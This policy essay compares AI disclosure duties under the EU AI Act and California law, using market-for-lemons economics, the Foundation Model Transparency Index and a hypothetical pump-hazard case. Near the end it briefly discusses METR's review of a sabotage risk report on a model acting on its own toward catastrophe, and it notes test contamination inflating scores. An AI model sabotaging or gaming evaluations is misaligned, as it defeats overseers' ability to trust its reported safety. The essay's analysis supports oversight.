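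The ruling provides some protection against invented explanations. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so misleading reasons from a simpler model shouldn't satisfy the GDPR. An authority or court can also examine trade secrets relevant to the explanation. But these powers help mostly after somebody complains, and people have little reason to complain about an explanation that seems plausible.

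Busuioc and colleagues criticised a draft of the AI Act that gave individuals no right to information. Article 86 addresses that criticism, but a deployer can explain only what it knows. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and when people challenged it, officials said they couldn't access its inputs. Busuioc and colleagues want public bodies to refuse to buy secret models, and to use models simple enough to inspect when they perform as well as opaque ones. With a simple model, the bank could tell the applicant what rule it had used, and an auditor could easily check whether that was true. Where only an opaque model will do, the applicant needs both an explanation and an independent inspector.

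### Chatbot notices

Article 50 of the AI Act requires much less information than an explanation would provide. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the conversation. The company that built Emma, the bank's chat assistant, must therefore make this clear to applicants. Because the duty falls on the developer, one design can inform the customers of every bank that buys the product. If Emma also tried to read applicants' emotions from their voices, the bank itself would have to tell them.

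Developers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they were talking to a machine. This exception fits the argument from deception well, because a notice is unnecessary if nobody is likely to mistake the machine for a person.

### Labels, hidden marks and detection tools

Lawmakers have three main options for images, sound and video. A visible label lets viewers see that AI made or altered something. A hidden mark is a signal that software can read, such as information attached to the file or a faint pattern in the pixels. A detection tool lets someone check a file for such marks.

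The AI Act splits the duty to mark and label AI-generated content between developers and deployers. Developers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, and these marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, since they know how they will use the content. They must also label AI-generated text that informs people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet disclosure is enough.

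The duty to label may not cover every deception. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The bank could argue that its video of a delighted borrower falls outside this definition because neither the borrower nor the loan is real, but viewers who applied because of the video would be just as deceived as if it imitated a real customer.

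A voluntary code of practice and official guidelines explain how to comply, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and that the guidelines are not binding.

California relies on hidden marks and detection. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, required developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures, let users add a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes how SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective immediately, rewrote these duties weeks after they took effect. The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, however few users it has. Developers no longer have to offer the visible label.

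The hidden disclosure must give the developer, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also show whether the system created or only altered the content, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A free "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. People can upload a file or enter a web address to check whether the developer's own system made the content. A negative result doesn't show that a video is genuine, because another company's system might have made it.

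| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Deployer, for deepfakes and some text | Developers no longer have to offer one |
| Hidden mark | Developer, for audio, images, video and text | Developer, for audio, images and video |
| Detection tool | Marks must be detectable, but Article 50 names no tool | Developer, free of charge |

A licensee might remove the marking from a system. If a California developer knows that a licensee has changed its system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to withdraw permission or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But developers don't have to check what licensees do, and since they must act only if they know about a change, the rule gives them a reason not to check.

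### Rules that protect the public more than the individual

People can't see hidden marks, so a mark helps a viewer only if she or a platform checks the file. The marks are more useful to platforms filtering content, journalists checking a suspicious video and police investigating a fraud. The European Commission cites misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among its reasons for Article 50, and it says the duties should support trust in the "information ecosystem". Only consumer deception is mainly a wrong to a particular person, and the other reasons concern safety or public welfare.

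The exception for edited text also suits a public-welfare aim better than an ethical one. Someone reading an AI-written news article may believe a journalist wrote it, and an editor's approval doesn't make that belief true. The exception makes more sense if lawmakers mostly want someone to answer for errors. A publisher might still owe readers a label if it knew they would care who wrote the article.

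California's visible label was optional for the person making the content, so it was never a guarantee to viewers either. Someone planning to deceive people would hardly have chosen it. SB 1000 therefore took little from viewers, but it made clearer that the law is mainly about tracing content. That may be a sensible goal, since a swindler who ignores every labelling rule may still leave a hidden mark.

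Safety and market aims also shape the AI Act's treatment of explanations. Busuioc and colleagues point out that the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and that its approach comes from product-safety law. This explains why so many of its duties concern what developers tell the businesses that use their systems. It also explains the exemption for systems already on the market, because product rules often apply only to new products. But an applicant whose bank refuses her in 2028 has the same ethical claim to an explanation whether the bank's model is new or several years old.

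## Public welfare: informed markets, shared knowledge and training-data disclosure

Product rules like those behind the AI Act exist partly because buyers often can't judge what they are buying. A clinic choosing between two medical chatbots can try both and compare prices, but it can't see whether the developers trained them on carefully kept records or on whatever they could find. Under the public-welfare justification, helping the clinic choose well is reason enough to require disclosure, even if nobody has wronged it and no disaster is expected.

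### How hidden quality can empty a market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

Suppose 100 suppliers each have one medical chatbot to sell, and half are sound. Clinics value a sound chatbot at $100,000 and an unsound one at $40,000. Suppliers won't sell a sound one for less than $80,000 or an unsound one for less than $30,000, because sound ones cost more to build. If clinics could tell them apart, every chatbot would sell. Each sale would create a gain shared between buyer and seller, $20,000 for a sound chatbot and $10,000 for an unsound one, for a total of $1.5 million.

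If clinics can't tell sound chatbots from unsound ones, a chatbot is worth 70 to them on average, so they will pay at most 70. That is too little for the suppliers of sound chatbots, who leave the market. Clinics soon realise that only unsound chatbots remain and won't pay more than 40. The total gain drops to 500, even though nobody has lied and every clinic would have paid 90 for a sound chatbot. Truthful disclosure brings the suppliers of sound chatbots back and restores the gain of 20 on each one they sell.

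But disclosure isn't always worth requiring. If more than two-thirds of the chatbots were sound, clinics would pay over 80 for an unknown one and every chatbot would sell. Disclosure would then stop suppliers of unsound chatbots from overcharging, but it wouldn't create any new gains. With half the chatbots sound, disclosure adds 1,000 in total, so requiring it of all 100 suppliers is worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than 10. Clinics also need a reason to believe the disclosures, because if suppliers can falsely claim that unsound chatbots are sound, clinics will ignore the claims and go on offering 70.

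### An experiment with AI lemons

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a market. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Sound systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent.

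Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which exposed most of the lemons, but a third scored well on tests despite poor training data. A smaller group, for whom nine in ten systems were lemons, also saw a data-quality rating that exposed the rest.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Systems with a high accuracy score | Sound systems among those | Extra correct decisions per ten, compared with seeing only names |
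|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The accuracy score became less useful as lemons became more common, because more of the high-scoring systems were lemons. Partial disclosure therefore helps buyers least in markets with many lemons, where they most need help. People who also saw the data-quality rating got about three more decisions in every ten right than people who saw only names. They still delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90 percent of the time.

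Participants who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, even after 30 rounds. They used AI too rarely when most systems were sound and too often when most were lemons. Accuracy scores helped people pick better systems when they used AI, but didn't make them use it more often.

The experiment couldn't test whether good suppliers leave the market, because prices were fixed and there were no real sellers. The lemons were also less accurate than a coin toss. A real clinic's bad chatbot would probably be wrong less often and less obviously, which would make experience an even poorer substitute for disclosure.

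### Why firms might disclose anyway, and why they often don't

If disclosure helps sound suppliers, they should want to disclose without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument, known as the unravelling argument, in 1981. Suppose four developers have products worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and buyers can check any claim. If all four are silent, buyers will pay the average, 70, so the developer with the best product does better by proving that it is worth 100. Buyers will then pay the other three only 60, their average, so the second developer proves that its product is worth 80. The average of the remaining two is 50, so the third developer discloses as well, and buyers conclude that the only silent developer has the worst product.

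Unravelling works only if buyers can verify claims, disclosure costs little, and buyers notice when sellers withhold information and assume the worst. In practice, as Erlei and colleagues describe, sellers publish favourable information, bury or delay the rest, and make products harder to compare. For example, makers of healthier foods tended to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often didn't.

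Even a developer with excellent training data may not disclose its sources, because the list would help rivals copy the data or help copyright owners sue. Buyers then can't treat silence as a sign of a bad product, so developers with poor data can stay silent without revealing that their data is poor.

### What developers disclose without being forced

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how far unravelling has gone. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on whether it discloses 100 items about a leading model, from the data and computing power behind it to how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest scores.

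| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items in 2025 and made others stricter, so the 17-point drop doesn't show how much less companies disclosed. For instance, companies no longer got credit for saying that a language model is capable of "text generation". But companies did become less open in some ways. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but didn't do so for its 2025 model. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

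IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, like IBM, scored much higher on average than those that also or mainly serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances because they take on some of the model's risks, and that consumers are less able to use details about training data. This fits the unravelling argument, which depends on buyers who ask questions and understand the answers.

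What companies chose to disclose also fits the pattern of selective reporting. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated the risks before release and reported the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, like the lemons with high accuracy scores in the experiment.

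Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Eight companies disclosed none of the five items about basic properties such as its size and mix of languages, and only IBM named its licensed sources. Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to copyright lawsuits. They also think companies have more choice than those companies admit, since IBM disclosed every item about the resources behind its model. Other companies may not find it easy to follow IBM's example, though. IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million, and a company spending far more on a frontier model has more to lose if a rival learns how it was built.

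### Benefits that buyers won't pay for

Even a market with perfectly informed buyers would produce too little information, because some people who need it aren't customers. A family living near a data centre may face higher electricity bills and drier rivers even if it never uses a chatbot, and the chatbot's customers have little reason to demand figures on the family's behalf. Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental effects of building their models.

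Information is also what economists call a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a summary of a chatbot's training data costs $50,000 to prepare and would save each of 1,000 clinics $100 of staff time. The summary is worth $100,000 in total, but no clinic would pay more than $100 for it. The developer could try to sell copies, but the first few buyers could share the summary with everyone else.

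Legislators and voters need information too. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points to Anthropic's reports on how people misuse its models, which help ground policy debates in real cases. One case in the September 2026 report was a domestic surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A legislator deciding whether to restrict AI surveillance learns more from a case like that than from general warnings. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and readers can't tell what it left out. Unlike Lazar's argument about power, this argument for disclosure also fails if legislators ignore what they read.

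### Companies as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg give another reason not to leave disclosure to companies. They treat secrecy about automated decisions as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't fully observe what the agent does. For example, a builder hired by a homeowner can use cheap pipes and plaster over them. In their view, organisations that use algorithms to make important decisions are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and secrecy lets them serve their own interests instead of the public's.

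Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game an open system or that rivals would steal it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these risks can be real, but don't think companies should decide when they are. They would start with disclosure of how often the system is wrong, which kinds of mistakes it makes and how results differ between groups, because this information reveals little to cheats or competitors. Lopsided errors or large gaps between groups would create a presumption that the company must disclose more, unless it could justify the pattern.

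Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 20 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, but accepts only 2 of every 100 who wouldn't. The bank loses money on bad loans, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant, so the bank may have chosen a balance of errors that suits itself. Publishing those two error rates would give a regulator reason to question the bank, without helping anyone fake a good application or copy the model.

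The first number is hard to obtain in lending, and Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes has the same problem. A bank can more easily report how often it refuses each group, though a gap between groups might have an innocent explanation. Taylor's proposal works better for decisions whose results somebody eventually observes. A private bank is also only arguably the public's agent, since its managers would say they work for the shareholders. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that label, because a bank that gains from hiding a flaw is a poor judge of whether the flaw should stay hidden.

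Cofone and Strandburg conclude that much less secrecy is justified than people commonly assume. They think lawmakers can ordinarily require disclosure of the characteristics of training data without harming innovation or encouraging gaming. California and the European Union have both tried to require such disclosure.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), known as AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, to describe their training data on their websites. The law covers free and paid systems released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no threshold for revenue or computing power. It exempts certain systems used for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

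Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
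7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

A legislative committee defended the bill on public-welfare grounds, arguing that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data was used to develop an AI product. But the duties became vaguer as the bill progressed. According to Shen and colleagues, after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with a high-level summary and allowed ranges instead of exact numbers. They also narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.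 The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to evaluate workers, but the law doesn't cover a conventional scoring model that ranks job applicants.

Conventus Law notes that the law does not define "high-level". Half of the topics are yes-or-no questions, so a developer could answer several of them with one word.

The first disclosures were mostly very general. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI posted a short document saying it uses publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a description that would fit almost any large language model. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google said that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal or consumer information. Anthropic provided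 the most detail and tried to address every topic.

A clinic couldn't learn from descriptions like OpenAI's or Google's which patients or years the medical records covered, and a novelist couldn't find out whether her book was in the data. In the lemons example, the clinic would still offer 70, because sound and unsound suppliers could both truthfully make such statements. The statements are slightly more useful to a legislator, who can now cite Google's own words as evidence that models are trained on personal information. According to Shen and colleagues, none of the three statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright or to change how developers train their models.

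Developers risk little under AB 2013 by disclosing too little about their training data. The law names no agency to enforce it, though the attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, where penalties reach $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure lost them money, and they can't collect penalties. Disclosing too much could cost developers far more if it leads to copyright claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. xAI has challenged the law in court.

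### The European template

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The template has three parts. The first covers the developer, the model and the overall size and type of the data. The second covers the sources, including public datasets, licensed data, websites, users and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content.

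The list of websites is probably the most useful part. Developers that collected data from the web must name the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can name fewer. For licensed data, developers mainly have to say whether they signed agreements with copyright owners, and they don't have to name the owners.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU training-data summary |
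|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI systems available to Californians | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Format | The developer's choice | The Commission's template |
| Websites used | A high-level summary of sources | The top 10 percent of domains |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A newspaper that finds its domain in such a list knows that the developer used its site. If the domain is missing, the newspaper learns only that it was not among the largest sources. A blog will rarely appear in the top 10 percent, even if the developer copied every post. The novelist may see that the developer used a site notorious for pirated books, but she still won't know whether her book was among them.

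The common format matters as much as the detail because it lets researchers compare summaries and see which developer relied most on a given kind of source. They couldn't do this if each company chose its own headings. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to improve transparency about training data, although their latest scores came too early to show any effect. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

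### Three disclosure fallacies

In a paper subtitled *Three Disclosure Fallacies*, Shen and colleagues argue that data-disclosure laws tend to assume three things that are often false: that the required information suits the law's goals, that companies will report it accurately, and that accurate reports will change what companies do. They don't oppose transparency, and several of them also worked on the Transparency Index.

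The first mistake produces the specification gap that lets a developer answer "yes" to a patient who wants to know about her own file. Different goals require different kinds of access. A high-level summary can show that a developer used varied sources, but an auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Sometimes no information about the data would be enough. A representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to under-represented groups during training, and later choices can make a model unfair even if its data is representative.

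Shen and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court orders against misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, though competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink while regulators were pursuing POM's own health claims.

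Summaries of AI training data are even harder to check. A laboratory can test a box of cereal, but nobody can work out everything a chatbot was trained on from its answers. Even if a chatbot reproduces a passage word for word, that passage may not have been in its training data, because models can piece text together from fragments. An inspector with access to the data could also miss a copied article if the developer had paraphrased it first.

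The third mistake is to expect a true disclosure to change behaviour. Readers may not understand it, or may have no alternative. If every chatbot that writes good news articles learned from copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects can only stop using them. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. When American law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more products started listing it because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. This left people with allergies fewer foods they could trust. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material carries a similar risk, since a company can avoid being wrong by always saying "may", without giving readers any useful information.

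These problems don't all have the same remedy. Lawmakers can narrow the specification gap by first deciding who should be able to do what. The novelist needs a way to search for her book, and the clinic needs a description of the medical records. Some aims require less disclosure than Shen and colleagues' examples suggest. A competition authority looking into exclusive data deals needs the names of the parties and the main terms, not the data itself.

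Enforcement needs an agency with staff, the right to inspect data in confidence, and larger penalties. If vagueness saves a company $1 million in expected legal costs and the agency catches one vague company in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make honesty worthwhile. The EU's penalties could reach that level, but California's are far lower. A legislature could also bar plaintiffs from using the summaries in court, which would make developers more candid, but copyright owners would lose much of the benefit. Completeness is the hardest thing to verify, because it is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a developer used the sources it listed than to prove that it used no others.

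Disclosure is more likely to have an effect if specialists read it first. Shen and colleagues want journalists, academics and nonprofits to translate complex disclosures for everyone else. The Transparency Index already does some of this by turning thousands of pages into scores that a purchasing manager can compare. Where customers have no alternative, better summaries can help only by giving legislators or regulators a reason to act. In that case, the law's defenders should give that as its justification instead of promising informed shoppers.

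### What "the public interest" doesn't rule out

The public-welfare justification could support disclosing almost anything about an AI company, because almost any fact could help somebody make a better decision. The other two justifications share this weakness less. The Index includes good candidates for disclosure, such as the overlap between training data and tests, but it also includes a company's organisational chart, its plans for future models and how it divides computing power between teams. Investors would like to see the plans and economists would learn from the computing figures, but competitors would learn from both.

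The public welfare justification doesn't require a definite reader or purpose, whereas the safety justification requires a plausible path to preventing harm and the ethical justification requires a particular person with a claim. The public benefits are many small improvements that nobody can trace, so supporters of a disclosure can always say that it is helping somewhere, and critics can't easily prove them wrong. Officials who dislike a company could also use the justification's vague language to demand embarrassing information from it.

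The justification therefore needs a stricter test than whether somebody might find a disclosure useful. Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest part of one by asking whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it might inform. A legislature could require answers to both questions for every item on its list, along with a rough estimate of how many people would decide differently and how much they would gain, and then check those estimates after a few years. Disclosure of the overlap between training data and tests would probably pass, because thousands of buyers rely on test scores that the overlap can inflate. A requirement to disclose a company's plans for future models would probably fail, because its rivals would use them most.

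Such a test would also have improved AB 2013. The law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but the answer for nearly every large model is yes, so the disclosure doesn't help buyers choose between them. The narrower question of which medical records a developer used, and from which years, would be much more useful to the clinic.

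## Where the three reasons make conflicting demands

The reason for requiring a disclosure affects who should receive it and how a legislature should answer most of the other questions that come up in drafting a transparency law.

| | Safety | Ethical duty | Public welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers whose models could do serious harm | Anyone who uses AI on people or uses their data, however small the model | Developers whose products many people buy or live with |
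| What | Hazards, precautions and incidents | That a system is a machine, how it used someone's data, why it decided as it did | Quality, data sources and effects on society |
| To whom | People who can prevent the harm | The particular people affected | Everyone |
| How much detail | Enough to act on, often technical | Enough to understand and contest, in plain words | Enough to compare, in a standard format |
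| When secrecy is acceptable | When publishing would help attackers more than defenders | When telling one person would wrong another | When disclosure would cost society more than it gains |
| Who may complain | A regulator, or an employee who sees a breach | The person who should have heard | Anyone, usually through a journalist, consumer group or official |
| When the duty ends | When the risk does | When the person knows, or knowingly waives the claim | When nobody uses the information, or it gets out anyway |

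Lazar's argument about power doesn't fit its column, because it would let any citizen complain, not just the person affected.

Two demands for transparency conflict when telling one audience defeats the reason for telling, or not telling, another. Demands can differ without conflicting. A developer can send a technical file to an agency and a plain letter to a patient.

### A dangerous skill learned from private messages

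Suppose a company plans to release a model in 60 days. During testing, it finds that the model can guide an untrained person through disabling the safety controls on a pump that hundreds of waterworks use. The pump's manufacturer needs 45 days to distribute a fix. The company investigates how the model learned this and finds that the training data included two million private messages it bought from a failed chat app. About 40,000 people wrote them, including some maintenance engineers swapping advice about the pumps.

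The safety justification applies mostly to the pump. The company should tell the manufacturer and the government everything on the first day and say nothing publicly until the waterworks have installed the fix. After that, a public account could help the makers of similar pumps. As with the hospital records, the messages matter for safety only if the model might repeat them. If it might, the company should fix that before announcing anything about the messages.

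The ethical justification mostly calls for disclosure about the messages. The company should tell each writer plainly that it has her messages and has trained a model on them, and it owes her this before release, while she can still object and the company can still retrain the model. People who drink the water have a weaker claim, since the company hasn't used their data or made decisions about them. Some would say, though, that anyone exposed to a serious risk is entitled to know about it.

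Under the public-welfare justification, the company should publish both facts by the release date. Businesses choosing a model would want to know where its data came from, and legislators would want to know that failed companies are selling their customers' conversations. Nobody would have to contact the writers individually.

The first conflict is between warning the writers and keeping the pump secret. Sending a letter to 40,000 people is close to publishing it. If one in a thousand posts it online, there will be 40 copies, and an engineer who remembers what she wrote might guess what the model learned from her. But the letter doesn't have to mention pumps. The company can leave out the pump for 45 days without telling anyone anything false, which under O'Neill's distinction is secrecy rather than deception.

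The ethical justification also conflicts with itself. To contact the people who wrote the messages, the company must first identify them, perhaps by matching usernames to other records, and some of them would object to that more than to the training. A public notice inviting people to ask about their own messages would avoid this problem, but the company would have to check identities to prevent, for example, a suspicious husband from looking up his wife's messages.

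If the fix takes 200 days instead of 45, the company has a harder choice. Waterworks could switch the pumps to manual control if they knew about the danger, but telling hundreds of them makes the information more likely to leak. Customers and legislators would meanwhile know nothing, and the safety justification sets no deadline for telling them. Postponing the release would be simplest, but a duty to disclose doesn't require that.

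Even if everything goes well, the duties end at different times. Once the waterworks have fixed the pumps and the company has retrained the model without the messages, little of the safety case remains, but the writers could still reasonably want to know that a company had bought and used their conversations.

California's laws would settle little of this. If the hazard were large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require a large developer to summarise its assessment of that risk when it released the model. AB 2013 would require the developer to say whether its training data included personal information. Neither law would require it to notify the manufacturer or the writers.

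### Telling the government first

Two companies made a real choice of this kind in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Several groups had by then learned different amounts:

- The US government heard first. The companies reported the weaknesses to it and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".
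- Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
- Operators of the most sensitive American government networks received advice to speed up their move to newer encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe guidance telling them which unapproved methods to remove.
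- The public learned on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and three days later that Anthropic and OpenAI were behind them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

In July, Anthropic had instead published a detailed description of two other weaknesses in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but neither weakness affected any system in use.

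The safety case for the December choice is strong because people could act on the warning without knowing the flaw. A bank can protect itself by switching to the newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses. The public-welfare objection is that a bank with a thousand old systems would want to know which to replace first. Vague warnings can also confuse people. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that seemingly mixed messages in the days before the statement left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the severity of the threat.

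People affected by the encryption weaknesses have a weaker ethical claim than the people who wrote the private messages. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so the companies did not create them or take anything from the people affected. Still, someone about to send a secret might reasonably want to know whether the encryption she relies on is weak.

Telling a government first is safe only if it uses the information for defence. The National Security Agency protects American networks, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, and a secret weakness in encryption could be useful for that. Outsiders can't check how the agency will use this weakness. When journalists asked the British agency why the details weren't public, its chief technology officer said that was a question "for NSA". The companies set no date or condition in their statement for publishing the rest.

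The invented case is harder than most. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI developers currently share so little that they could share much more without giving up anything important. Developers could, for example, describe risks in general terms or publish what their competitors already know. Bommasani and colleagues don't expect privacy to be much of an obstacle either, except for disclosures about internal training data or detailed records of use. The private messages in the invented case fall within that exception.

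### Public summary, regulator's file, researcher access

The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different versions. The company with the pump problem might divide its information like this:

| Tier | Contents | Justification it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Testing found a hazard in industrial equipment, since fixed; the data included private messages from a failed chat app | Public welfare |
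| Regulator's file | The pump's name, full test results and the contract for the messages | Safety, if the regulator can act |
| Access for vetted researchers | The model and samples of the data, on confidential terms | Safety and public welfare, by checking the other two tiers |

Tiered disclosure leaves out two groups. The pump's manufacturer is neither a regulator nor a researcher, so somebody has to be responsible for passing the warning on to it. The people who wrote the messages have no tier either, and the public summary won't tell them whether the company used their own messages. Tiered disclosure mostly reconciles safety with public welfare, but a law that also rests on an ethical duty needs a separate way to answer individuals.

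Developers usually decide what goes in each tier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts this until the risks of disclosing different kinds of information are clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's policy, which says that the company "may" give unredacted versions to outside testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate", but does not commit it to doing so. SB 53 also lets developers make their own redactions, as long as they give reasons.

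An outsider can check these decisions, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR the full text, including five passages it was cutting from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed text affected METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But one of the four passages cut to protect intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought some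 information from one passage could have been public with little downside.

This check covered only what Anthropic wrote in the report. METR didn't review whether the report should also have included things Anthropic told it privately, even though some of those answers led METR to soften or drop criticisms. In at least one case, readers can see that METR withdrew an objection but not why.

METR's review was also voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes firmer terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The company could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would control the rest of the report and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The paper also considers letting a company block publication of the findings altogether. This might persuade more companies to take part, but the public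 would learn only that a review had happened.

Researchers have proposed similar rules for their own work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would let researchers who claim that a model is safe in a paper for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, choose how much evidence to make public, but a confidential panel could overrule them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold something immediately record that they did so and why, then release the material once the risk has fallen. A law could use both ideas by letting a regulator overrule a company's redactions and requiring each redaction to come with a condition for lifting it.

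The public tier can also fail to inform readers when nothing in it is secret. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that readers couldn't identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developers' own accounts of them. The changes readers would miss tended to loosen the frameworks, though the paper doesn't claim that anyone meant to hide them. A marked-up copy that showed every edit and made the important ones stand out would solve most of the problem without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

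### Is a law with several reasons stronger?

Supporters of a disclosure law often give many reasons for it. Bommasani and colleagues defend openness about training data on grounds of competition, safety, security and copyright, each of which raises a different question. A developer that says its data comes from "public and licensed sources" gives information relevant to all four questions without resolving any of them.

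Extra reasons help only if they support the same duty. Suppose a legislature is 70 percent sure that each of three reasons is sound, and each could fail independently of the others. If any one of them would justify the whole duty, the chance that the duty is justified is 97 percent. If each supports only a different third of the duty, the chance that all of it is justified is 34 percent.

A published safety framework can serve two of the reasons at once. Outsiders can use it to catch a developer breaking its promises, which serves safety, and customers can use it to compare developers, which serves public welfare. Training-data disclosure is harder to fit into one document because patients, clinics and competition authorities need different information, yet AB 2013 gives them all the same web page. The EU's AI Act does better by requiring different disclosures for different audiences. The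 AI Office receives detailed reports on the most capable models, the public gets a summary of the training data, and a person affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask for an explanation.

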